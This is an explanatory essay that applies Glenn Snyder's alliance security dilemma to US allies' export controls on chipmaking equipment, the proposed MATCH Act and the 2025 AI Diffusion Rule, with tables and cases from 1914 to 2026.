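# Glenn Snyder's Alliance Security Dilemma and US Allies' Choices on AI Chips and Military AI

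## What did Glenn Snyder say allies fear, and why?

The alliance security dilemma, a concept from international relations, is the choice members of a military alliance repeatedly face between backing a partner in its quarrels and holding back. A state that backs its partner may end up in a war over something it cares little about, but if it holds back, the partner may do the same when the state needs support. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984) gave the idea its standard form in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, using cases from the European great powers of 1904 to 1914 and the NATO of the early 1980s. He wrote about armies and treaties. His reasoning might also fit the American requests that the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, or the sharing of military AI systems among allies, but Snyder made neither extension, and each needs its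 own evidence.

Scholars still use Snyder's dilemma. In *High, Dry and Allied*, Rubin (2026) starts from European NATO members' worry that the United States might not defend them, which has grown since Donald Trump returned to the US presidency in early 2025. Rubin then uses the dilemma to argue that a state may morally break its promise to defend an ally if it reasonably believes the ally is about to pull it into a conflict and it cannot lower that risk by voicing its concerns.

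### Why states ally in the first place

Snyder's argument begins before any alliance exists, with several states of roughly equal strength. None is aggressive, but none can be sure that the others aren't. Wars also move too fast for a state to find allies once fighting starts, which Snyder thought had been true since about 1870. Each state can seek allies or abstain. This choice is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all do better if none defect than if all do. The payoffs rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) but don't measure how much better one outcome is than another.

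| | The others abstain | The others ally |
|---|---|---|
| **The state abstains** | 3 (moderate security, no obligations) | 1 (isolation) |
| **The state allies** | 4 (a place in the strongest coalition) | 2 (two rival blocs) |

In both columns, the lower row gives the higher payoff, 4 rather than 3 and 2 rather than 1. So every state allies and ends up with 2, when all could have had 3 if none had allied. Each has taken on commitments to other states' interests and gained little safety in return.

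Snyder called this an idealized model and noted two exceptions. If a state clearly shows itself to be expansionist, an alliance against it is no longer self-defeating. States much weaker than their partners also have different reasons for allying. This second exception covers nearly every current US ally, so the first stage of the theory explains little about why the Netherlands or Japan is in an alliance, and the second stage is the useful one for them.

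### Supporting a partner or holding back

Once the blocs have formed, each member must decide whether to support a partner that gets into a dispute with the common adversary.

Snyder said that allies have two opposing fears, abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give the support that a state expected, and it ranges from reneging on one specific obligation to leaving the alliance. Entrapment is being drawn into an ally's conflict over interests that the state does not share, or shares only in part. Snyder believed that Michael Mandelbaum had introduced both ideas in *The Nuclear Revolution* (1981).

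Supporting an ally lowers the risk of abandonment because it reassures the ally and gives the supporter a reputation for loyalty. But an ally that is sure of support may become more stubborn and aggressive, which is how entrapment happens, and a state firmly committed to one ally has fewer chances of finding another. Withholding support keeps the state's options open and restrains the ally. Snyder compared this restraint to deterrence. A state deters an opponent by threatening to use force against it, and restrains an ally by threatening not to use force on its behalf. But an ally left alone in one crisis may stay away from the next or look for friends elsewhere. For Snyder, the situation is a dilemma because it is hard to choose when either option may turn out badly.

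Entrapment is easy to confuse with chain-ganging, in which allies pull one another into war because each thinks its survival depends on the others. The idea comes from Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) influenced Glenn Snyder a good deal. "If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow," Waltz wrote of 1914, since the collapse of Austria-Hungary would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. Christensen and Jack Snyder, a different political scientist from Glenn, developed the idea in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990). They argued that chain-ganging is likely among several roughly equal powers when governments believe that attackers have the advantage, because an ally might then fall quickly. When governments believe that defenders have the advantage, they tend to leave the fighting to others. Glenn Snyder's dilemma depends on a state being able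 to threaten to stay out of its ally's war, which a state in a chain gang cannot do because its ally's defeat would also be its own.

An invented example shows how the two fears trade off. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if abandoned and 40 if entrapped, and wants to keep its expected loss low. If it doesn't support its ally, the chance of abandonment is 20% and the chance of entrapment is 10%. Supporting the ally cuts the chance of abandonment to 5% but raises the chance of entrapment to 40%.

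| Choice | Loss from abandonment | Loss from entrapment | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold support | 20% of 100 = 20 | 10% of 40 = 4 | 24 |
| Support, and support buys loyalty | 5% of 100 = 5 | 40% of 40 = 16 | 21 |
| Support, but support buys no loyalty | 20% of 100 = 20 | 40% of 40 = 16 | 36 |

Here supporting the partner is the better choice for the state, but only slightly. Support adds 12 to the state's expected loss from entrapment, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of abandonment by more than 12 percentage points. In the last row, support doesn't lower that chance at all and only raises the state's risk of war.

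On these numbers, a frightened ally has reason to do what its protector asks only if obeying changes what the protector does. People often say that fear alone is enough, but in the last row the ally expects to be deserted whatever it does, so it has no reason to make sacrifices to stay loyal.

### What makes each fear stronger

The probabilities in a real alliance depend a good deal on how much the partners need each other. A state is directly dependent on an ally when it needs that ally's military help against an opponent. It is indirectly dependent when it could defend itself well enough but has a strategic interest in keeping the ally out of the opponent's hands. Snyder observed that the stronger partner is usually less directly dependent and more indirectly dependent. In Cold War NATO, an extreme case, Western Europe needed American forces, while the United States did not need European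 forces in the same way but wanted to contain Soviet power.

Dependence also determines which ally promises more to keep the alliance together. Before 1914, France strengthened its ties with Russia by promising more itself, but strengthened its ties with Britain by getting the British to promise more. Snyder argues that France was the more dependent partner in its relationship with Russia and the less dependent one in its relationship with Britain, so it had bargaining power with the British that it lacked with the Russians.

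In *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that a weak ally may fear both abandonment and entrapment more than its protector fears either, because it can neither stop the protector from acting nor easily escape the consequences. In the late 1950s, for instance, Japan feared that the American bases on its soil would draw it into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China, and its treaty with Washington gave it little say in the matter. Much of the literature instead associates weak allies with fear of abandonment and strong allies with fear of entrapment. In the paper's account, a strong ally worries more about entrapment mainly because it worries so little about abandonment, and it can refuse a war it does not want.

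Allies with shared interests fear entrapment less, almost by definition, because a state that cares about a dispute for its own reasons is defending its own interests. But two allies may agree that a third country is dangerous and still disagree about which of its actions are worth fighting over.

The wording of the commitment also matters, and here the needs of the alliance conflict with those of deterrence. A weak, ambiguous promise gives a state bargaining power over its ally, because the ally cannot be sure of help and so has reason to cooperate. A firm, explicit promise is more convincing to the adversary but leaves the state less room to stay out of a conflict. Past behaviour also affects how allies read any promise. Rubin lists France's failure to assist Russia in the war of 1904–05 among the documented cases of abandonment, and a state with that experience has reason to discount the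 next assurance it receives.

### How policy toward the adversary feeds back

Each ally also faces what Snyder called the adversary dilemma, a choice between firmness and conciliation toward an opponent. If the opponent wants only to keep what it has, conciliation can reduce tension, while firmness may start a spiral of mutual alarm. If the opponent wants to expand, conciliation invites further demands and firmness may stop them. The choice is hard because a state does not know which kind of opponent it has.

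The two dilemmas interact. A state that stands firm against the adversary reassures its ally, which lowers the risk of abandonment, but it may also embolden the ally and raise the risk of entrapment. A state that conciliates the adversary restrains its ally, but the ally may suspect that the state is preparing to change sides and decide to do so first.

Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in the decade before 1914, faced this dilemma. He understood that Germany felt encircled and that Britain's increasingly close ties with France and Russia were provoking it. According to Snyder, Grey could do little about this, because any serious attempt to conciliate Germany risked abandonment by France and Russia. By July 1914 Britain was trying to restrain its partners without alienating them and deter Germany without provoking it. This required ambiguous messages, which every recipient could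 misread. Snyder judged that such a mixed strategy offers a better outcome than either pure strategy if it works, but risks a worse one if it fails. Historians still disagree about whether a clear stand either way would have prevented the war.

### Two superpowers, and no domestic politics

Grey's problem belonged to a multipolar system, in which several great powers could all change partners. Snyder's main claim is that the dilemma is milder in a bipolar system, where two superpowers far outweigh everyone else. The smaller allies have no comparable protector to turn to, and the superpower has its own strategic reasons to defend them, whether or not they please it. Abandonment is therefore less likely on both sides, and each member can deal with the adversary as it sees fit without much fear of breaking the alliance. Snyder argued that NATO's members quarrelled so persistently in the early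 1980s because they could do so with little risk of abandonment. Waltz had stated a similar general rule, that states able to switch partners freely have more rigid strategies than states that cannot.

The claim can be tested against present-day cases, though Snyder did not propose this test. If the rivalry between the United States and China has made the world bipolar again, American allies should be able to refuse Washington's requests fairly openly, and fear of abandonment should not drive their choices. If an ally complies mainly because it fears losing American protection, that is evidence against either the claim or the assumption that the system is bipolar. The European anxieties that Rubin describes already fit the claim poorly. The test may apply less well to Japan, because Snyder's remarks on bipolarity were chiefly about NATO. He noted that bipolar alliances outside Europe have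 "somewhat different dynamics", but did not explore them.

Snyder's omission of domestic politics provides a second test. In a footnote, he granted that internal politics is important but said he would not mention it again, citing theoretical economy and lack of space. A later note does mention it, conceding that domestic and constitutional considerations held Grey back in 1914. Otherwise, the actors in the article are states that calculate, and companies, parliaments and voters play no part. So if a government changes its policy after an election or under pressure from a large firm, while its dependence on its ally and the threat from its adversary stay the same, Snyder's theory does not explain the change.

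Snyder kept the basic scheme in his later book, *Alliance Politics* (1997), and built a fuller theory of how alliances form and how their members manage them. He examined 22 episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914, so the detailed historical support for the theory comes from a multipolar Europe.

### How often does entrapment happen?

The main empirical objection is that there seems to be very little evidence for one of the two fears, entrapment. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021), a review of existing research for RAND, an American policy research organization, reports that scholars have not identified any case of US entrapment in war. They have found entanglement, in which an alliance commitment or a concern for reputation draws a state into a conflict even though its ally has done nothing reckless.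 Entanglement helped bring American forces into three wars (Korea, Vietnam and Libya) and two Taiwan Strait confrontations that stopped short of war, though it was never the only cause.

This result depends partly on how entrapment is defined. Priebe and colleagues count a case as entrapment only if an American commitment emboldens an ally to behave aggressively and the United States then fights to defend it. Snyder's definition requires only that the conflict be over interests the state does not fully share, so some of the wars that the RAND review classifies as entanglement might count as entrapment under his definition. The review also covers only the United States, the country best able to refuse its allies. We can learn little from it about how often the United States has pulled a smaller ally into a conflict.

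An emboldened ally can also strengthen deterrence, because an adversary may hesitate to press a state that has become more willing to fight. Benson (2013) shows this with a formal model and compares an alliance to insurance, since a state with a guarantee, like a driver with a policy, has an incentive to take more risks. Most alliance scholars, including Snyder, treat this incentive as a danger.

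The more general reply is that entrapment can shape policy even if it is rare. Peh, Park and Paik cite the alliance scholar Alexander Lanoszka's view that entrapment is rare because states worry about it and try to prevent it. Their own evidence is South Korea's conduct in three crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18, when Washington was considering military force and Seoul would have suffered the consequences.

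In each crisis South Korea tried to slow the United States down without seeming disloyal. In 1994 it opposed a rapid American troop deployment, sought China's help in bringing North Korea back to talks, and later agreed to pay most of the cost of the settlement. A decade later it joined only part of an American-led programme to intercept weapons shipments, yet it sent troops to Iraq despite protest at home, which gave Washington a reason to soften its position on North Korea. In 2017 President Moon Jae-in insisted that nobody should take military action on the peninsula without Seoul's consent, or at least prior consultation, while his officials kept in close touch with the White House. Such combinations make sense for a government with both of Snyder's fears, since fear of abandonment alone would have favoured plain support and fear of entrapment alone would have favoured distance.

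Peh, Park and Paik's study supports the claim that fear of entrapment shapes policy, but it does not test whether those policies prevented a war. They acknowledge that other things mattered in 1994, including former president Jimmy Carter's visit to North Korea and Washington's own view of how damaging a war would be. The crises they studied were also extreme. They expect weak allies to act in this way mainly when the danger of entrapment is severe, and a dispute over export licences is much less dangerous than an air strike on a nuclear reactor.

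Peh, Park and Paik do consider domestic politics, which Snyder set aside. South Korean conservatives usually favour deterrence and closeness to Washington, while progressives favour engagement with the North, so party politics might explain the whole pattern. Two of the three crises cannot test this, because progressives were in office and would probably have urged caution anyway. The test therefore depends on Kim Young-sam, a conservative who began the first crisis as a hawk and turned toward restraint as war came to look possible. Peh, Park and Paik conclude that the fear of entrapment overrode party loyalty. Kim's shift is good evidence against a purely partisan explanation, but weaker evidence against a domestic one, because by their own account he was sensitive to public opinion, and South Koreans were stockpiling food in the summer of 1994.

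## Why did the Netherlands and Japan restrict chipmaking equipment, and why do the Dutch now resist?

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It had consulted allies but acted alone, and the policy could not have worked for long without their cooperation. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, American companies dominated several kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the new rules listed 11 advanced types that had no foreign substitute. China would probably have needed decades to replace these machines by itself, but might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

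Until then, Dutch and Japanese firms had seen little reason to spend billions building rival machines for a small share of the market. But once American firms had to leave China, a newcomer could have had the Chinese market to itself and later used its earnings to compete with the Americans elsewhere. The United States would then have lost sales and strengthened its competitors while barely slowing China.

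The administration also wanted to block sales of lithography machines to China. Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99% of the world market for the main types in 2019. The most important, ASML in the Netherlands, is the only maker of EUV machines. The Dutch government had stopped licensing EUV sales to China in 2019, so only sales of the older DUV machines were still in question. For this policy, the United States needed the cooperation of two allies that depend on it for their defence.

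### The 2023 deal

In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding". They published no text, which the think tank CSIS attributed to a hope of avoiding Chinese retaliation. CSIS's sources confirmed that the allies would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines and would not sell China replacements for the American equipment it could no longer buy. According to CSIS, the United States had moved first partly to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it would not bear itself.

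The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament about the new controls in a letter of 8 March 2023. She wrote that they were meant to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, avoid strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. She did not mention China or ASML by name. From September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its newer DUV immersion machines, which print finer patterns by passing the light through water.

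Japan announced its own rules on 31 March 2023 and put them into force that July. They covered 23 items, including equipment for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. Exporters needed individual licences to ship these items anywhere outside a group of 42 friendly countries and regions. The Japanese government denied that it was coordinating with Washington or targeting any country. This denial is weak evidence about its motives, because a government worried about retaliation would avoid naming China whatever its reasons.

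The Dutch rules cost ASML little at first. In March 2023 the company said it expected no material effect on its finances. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. ASML could still sell older DUV machines, and Chinese chipmakers were buying ahead of further restrictions.

Further restrictions followed in October 2023, when the United States claimed jurisdiction over two older ASML immersion models bound for advanced Chinese factories if they contained any American parts, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government put both models under its own licensing. This matching control restricted more sales, but it brought the decision on each licence back to the Dutch government.

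### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which Republicans and Democrats introduced in April 2026, would apply the same method to far more equipment. American officials would list the machines that China cannot yet make in volume to a comparable standard, along with the Chinese factories that need special restrictions. They would then ask allied governments to impose equivalent controls by a deadline. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would extend American controls to that ally's exports.

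FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it is aimed mainly at the Netherlands and Japan and that the original House deadline was 150 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' later *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is somewhat more lenient than the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
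|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| DUV machines | All immersion machines, by name | Machines under existing US control-list entries |
| Servicing, if an ally refuses | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both texts define servicing to include repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting, so the bill would reach machines that ASML sold years ago. Both also exempt sales to existing factories in China that belong to foreign companies, such as South Korean or Taiwanese chipmakers.

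The legal reach comes from the definition of an "applicable item", which includes any foreign product with more than zero percent American content. It also includes products containing chips that were presumably made with American technology or equipment. That definition would cover almost every modern machine. It would certainly cover ASML's DUV machines, since the company makes light sources for them in San Diego.

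If an ally later adopts equivalent controls, the United States can lift its own, but the American controls return if the ally weakens its rules. So an ally loses the Chinese sales whether it agrees or refuses, and can choose only which government denies the licences. Refusing might even have an advantage, because an overruled Dutch government could tell Beijing that the decision was not its own.

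The bill was close to passage in early December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the chip bills for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described him as the last lawmaker who had to approve attaching them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal gives the allies' deadline as 150 days and reports that negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so.

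### The Dutch protest and Japan's silence

The Dutch government opposed the bill while staying close to the United States in other ways. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of states formed in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips and AI. That same month, Dutch ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). South Korea similarly combined resistance with loyalty to the United States during the Korean crises.

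Dutch objections hardened in November. The government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November, The Hague Insider described the latest message from Prime Minister Rob Jetten's government and its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as one of its strongest warnings yet (*Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act as Dutch Parliament rallies*, 2026). Members of parliament then wrote to the US Congress, arguing that the bill risked undermining the technological lead it was supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

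At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of Politico's reporting. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that EU officials were already considering countermeasures. The EU has had a law for responding to economic coercion since 2023, but it is still far from using it in this dispute. By 7 December, Sjoerdsma was making another trip to Washington in a last attempt to stop the bill, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026).

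Japan's position is much harder to establish. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon as exposed to the same rules. Yet the coverage records protests from several European capitals and no comparable statement from Tokyo. The Japanese government may support the bill, object to it in private, or be letting the Dutch risk a public quarrel that would also benefit Japanese firms.

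Japan has had reason to worry about China's response. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan tightened its controls further, and that Toyota feared for its supply of critical minerals. Fear of retaliation would explain reluctance to endorse the bill, but not reluctance to criticise it.

### Congress and allied firms during the Cold War

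From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies had a standing body for such disputes, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It kept common lists of goods that members would not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty and worked largely in secret. Its decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block a change. National governments enforced the controls, some more strictly than others.

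In the best-known failure, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines for shaping propellers in the early 1980s, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controllers. American officials said the machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. When the story became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol and the Senate voted for a broad import ban. The final law of 1988 banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm. By then Japan had increased the penalties in its own export law.

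The affair resembles the present one in that Congress threatened to restrict access to the American market, not to withdraw American protection, although Japan and Norway both relied heavily on that protection. The important difference is that Toshiba Machine had broken rules Japan had already accepted, while ASML's present sales are legal under Dutch law.

For that reason, the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline is a closer match. The Reagan administration extended American controls to European firms supplying the pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their firms to honour the contracts, and President Reagan lifted the measures within five months. NATO survived the quarrel easily, as Snyder's account of alliances in a two-superpower world would predict. The Netherlands' open refusal in 2026 also fits that account, at least on the surface.

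### Four explanations

Neither CSIS nor most reporting on the MATCH Act uses Snyder's theory, so applying it here is an inference, and there are at least three competing explanations.

| Explanation | What moves the ally | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of abandonment | Possible loss of American military protection | The ally concedes more as its doubts about protection grow, or officials tie export decisions to troops and guarantees |
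| Supply-chain coercion | Possible loss of American parts, technology or customers | The ally concedes only on goods that American law can reach |
| Shared view of the threat | China's military use of the machines | The ally acts unasked, or keeps its controls when the United States relaxes its own |
| Commercial interest | Its firms' sales | The scope of controls follows what firms can afford to lose |

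Fear of abandonment does not fit the timing of the Dutch decisions. The Dutch agreed to new controls in 2023, when the United States was leading the effort to arm Ukraine, and refused in 2026, when European doubts about American protection were much greater. The theory could still explain the refusal if the Dutch had given up on American protection by 2026, but then it would fit both agreement and refusal, and only evidence of what ministers believed could settle the matter. The Dutch letter of 2023 and the Japanese announcement do not mention American protection, but this isn't decisive because governments rarely put such fears in writing.

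The Dutch may also have less to fear from refusing than it seems. 葉 cites a senior European official who said that when the EU complained about the bill, the White House described it as Congress's own initiative. If the president is not asking for the restrictions, resisting the bill is a poor measure of whether an ally is willing to defy its protector.

Fear of abandonment fits Japan better than the Netherlands. Japan hosts American forces, is close to China and has no equivalent of the EU to support it, and it has been quieter than the Netherlands. But Japan might behave the same way if its leaders, being so close to China, simply shared the American view of the threat. A leaked or declassified record showing that Tokyo disliked a control but adopted it to protect the alliance would point to fear of abandonment instead.

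The coercion explanation rests on Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks often run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it. The MATCH Act follows this pattern closely, with American components as the hub. Among the allies' own rules, the Dutch decision of September 2024 is the best evidence for the theory, because it came after the United States had asserted jurisdiction over the machines it covered.

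It explains the January 2023 deal less well. The United States could already have threatened to extend its jurisdiction, and that possibility may have influenced the talks even if nobody mentioned it. But the Netherlands and Japan had chokepoints too, which CSIS judged "even stronger" than the American ones. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) that in such relationships, the side that depends less on the other has the bargaining power. In 2023 it was not obvious which side depended less, and the terms look like a bargain, since the allies got secrecy, their own wording and room to keep selling older machines.

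There is evidence that Japan and the Netherlands shared the American view of the threat, up to a point. Japan's National Security Strategy of December 2022, published a month before the deal, called China Japan's greatest strategic challenge. In April 2023, the Dutch intelligence service named China as the greatest threat to Dutch economic security. According to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), the EU said it shared the American aim even while opposing the bill. The Dutch also kept their controls after the United States began allowing some advanced Nvidia chips into China, which is hard to explain if they were only following American orders.

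Reiners (2026) writes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that European governments do not share the American interest in weakening China's AI sector, and argues that Europe even benefits from Chinese competition with the leading American laboratories. A government can agree with the US on keeping chipmaking machines away from the Chinese military and still see no reason to stop servicing older ones in commercial factories.

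Commercial interest alone would have led the Netherlands and Japan to keep selling chipmaking equipment to China in 2023. American firms were shut out, so Dutch and Japanese companies had an unusual chance to take over their Chinese customers, but the two governments gave it up. Commercial interest does explain how far the controls went. The Dutch accepted restrictions that ASML called immaterial and are resisting ones that would hurt its business more. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, and 葉 reports that JPMorgan estimates the proposed controls would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. Germany also has a stake, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts.

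Firms also help decide what governments regard as a national interest. "The MATCH Act is disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy," Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes said. Snyder's theory leaves out domestic politics, so it does not account for how harm to a company comes to be seen as harm to the country.

Japan complicates the commercial explanation. Its government has not protested, though one that simply defended its firms' sales presumably would have by now. Tokyo Electron, the country's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, got almost half of its revenue from China in the April–June quarter of 2024, although that was a peak period for Chinese buying and the figure is not directly comparable with ASML's for 2026.

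The simplest explanation of the Dutch record is that the government agreed with part of the American case in 2023 and could act on it at little cost, while the 2026 request costs much more and comes as an order. This explanation doesn't assume that the Dutch feared abandonment. But the cost and the way the US asked changed together, so we can't tell which the Dutch mind more. If they accepted equally costly controls after a negotiation, that would show that the way the US asked mattered more.

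### Is this entrapment?

The Dutch have reason to fear Chinese retaliation. Reiners notes that China's 2025 export controls on rare earths, a response to American trade measures, also hit European companies. If ASML had to stop servicing Chinese customers, Reiners thinks China might punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. The Dutch had already faced such pressure when China banned exports in the Nexperia dispute.

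Snyder's concept partly applies here. The Netherlands would be suffering in a contest between the United States and China over interests it only partly shares. Dutch concessions may also have emboldened the United States, since larger American requests followed each one. However, American lawmakers had their own reasons to ask for more and might have done so anyway.

 

"Exposure to retaliation" describes the Dutch position more accurately than "entrapment", because Snyder had war in mind. Lost sales and a shortage of minerals are smaller harms than war, and governments can reverse them. The Dutch also couldn't stay out by withholding support, because the MATCH Act would extend American law to Dutch machines whether or not the Dutch government agreed.

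For Japan, the line between economic and military harm is less clear. In January 2026, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that an attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. American bases in Japan would probably be involved in any such war. When the Japanese government weighs controls on chipmaking equipment, it therefore has to consider the kind of conflict Snyder had in mind, even if the immediate penalty is only commercial.

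## Did the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and later US reversals amount to abandonment?

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries, including more than half of NATO's members, could buy from the United States, whereas the dispute over chipmaking equipment is about what allies may sell to China.

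### How the rule sorted countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It also required one for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. Exceptions divided the world into three groups.

Companies in 18 favoured places could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain and Italy. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The existing strict rules continued for Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Every other country fell into a middle group, which faced limits.

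The rule expressed these limits in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) let each country in the middle group import up to 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, and exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put that exemption at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* names the chip as Nvidia's H100. At about 15,824 TPP per H100 (26,900,000 ÷ 1,700), the country limit comes to about 49,900 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,824).

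| Who could import | Limit in TPP | Nvidia H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, in small orders, per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–27 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| One country whose government gave the US assurances | up to 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |
| One approved national data centre operator, by 2027 | 5.064 billion | about 320,000 |

Small orders and purchases by approved operators did not count toward the country limit, so it was looser than it looks. Approved operators from the favoured group or the United States could put up to 7% of their computing power in any one middle-group country, and up to 25% in all of them together. American operators had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. People everywhere could still use advanced models over the internet, but approved operators needed American permission to train the most advanced models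 in a middle-group country.

Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) names the 17 that were not, and Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025), in *USA nakładają ograniczenia na eksport zaawansowanych układów scalonych*, point out that these included every state that had joined since 2004. Of NATO's 31 members other than the United States, 12 were in the group and 19 were not, including Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Turkey. The group also included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, whose defence treaty with the United States ended in 1980, so it did not simply follow alliance membership.

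### What the excluded allies said

The European Commission objected the same day. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said that the EU cooperated closely with the United States on security and was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of divisions in the EU's single market and damage to the three countries' AI industries. The Baltic ministers' objections were economic, although all three countries border Russia and depend heavily on NATO.

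Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that Washington had given no warning and "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). In its *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), the Polish computing society PTI asked the incoming administration to move Poland into the first group, citing the country's part in the missions in Afghanistan and Iraq, its purchases of American weapons and its role on NATO's eastern flank. The letter connects chips to the alliance more directly than any of the government statements, but PTI did not speak for the government.

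The immediate harm to Poland was small. Its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, expected the country to use less than 10% of its limit in 2025, or fewer than 5,000 H100s, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025). He was more worried about later years, because he thought American decisions had become arbitrary and therefore hard to plan around. His concern fits fear of abandonment fairly well, since a small slight matters more if it suggests how an ally will behave in a crisis. It also fits a customer's ordinary worry about an unreliable supplier.

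### Loyalty or smuggling risk?

The rule was not abandonment in Snyder's narrow sense of reneging on a specific obligation. The NATO treaty commits members to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but it contains no commitment on chips. Under Article 2, members will "seek to eliminate conflict in their international economic policies", but this is too general to entitle any of them to a given number of chips. The Polish foreign ministry did report one specific American promise, to consult Poland after the announcement. American and Polish officials met on 16 January, and Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reported that talks would continue until mid-May.

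It is harder to judge whether the US abandoned Poland in the wider sense of withholding support. Poland had been able to buy these chips freely, so it had some reason to expect that it still could. But by "support" Snyder meant backing an ally in a dispute with an adversary, and Poland was not in such a dispute over chips. "Unequal treatment" therefore describes what happened better than "abandonment".

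Another possible explanation, unrelated to loyalty, is that Poland fell short on export controls and industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without restrictions. It listed a place as favoured if its government had measures to prevent diversion and local firms were likely to use advanced AI to advance security interests shared with the United States.

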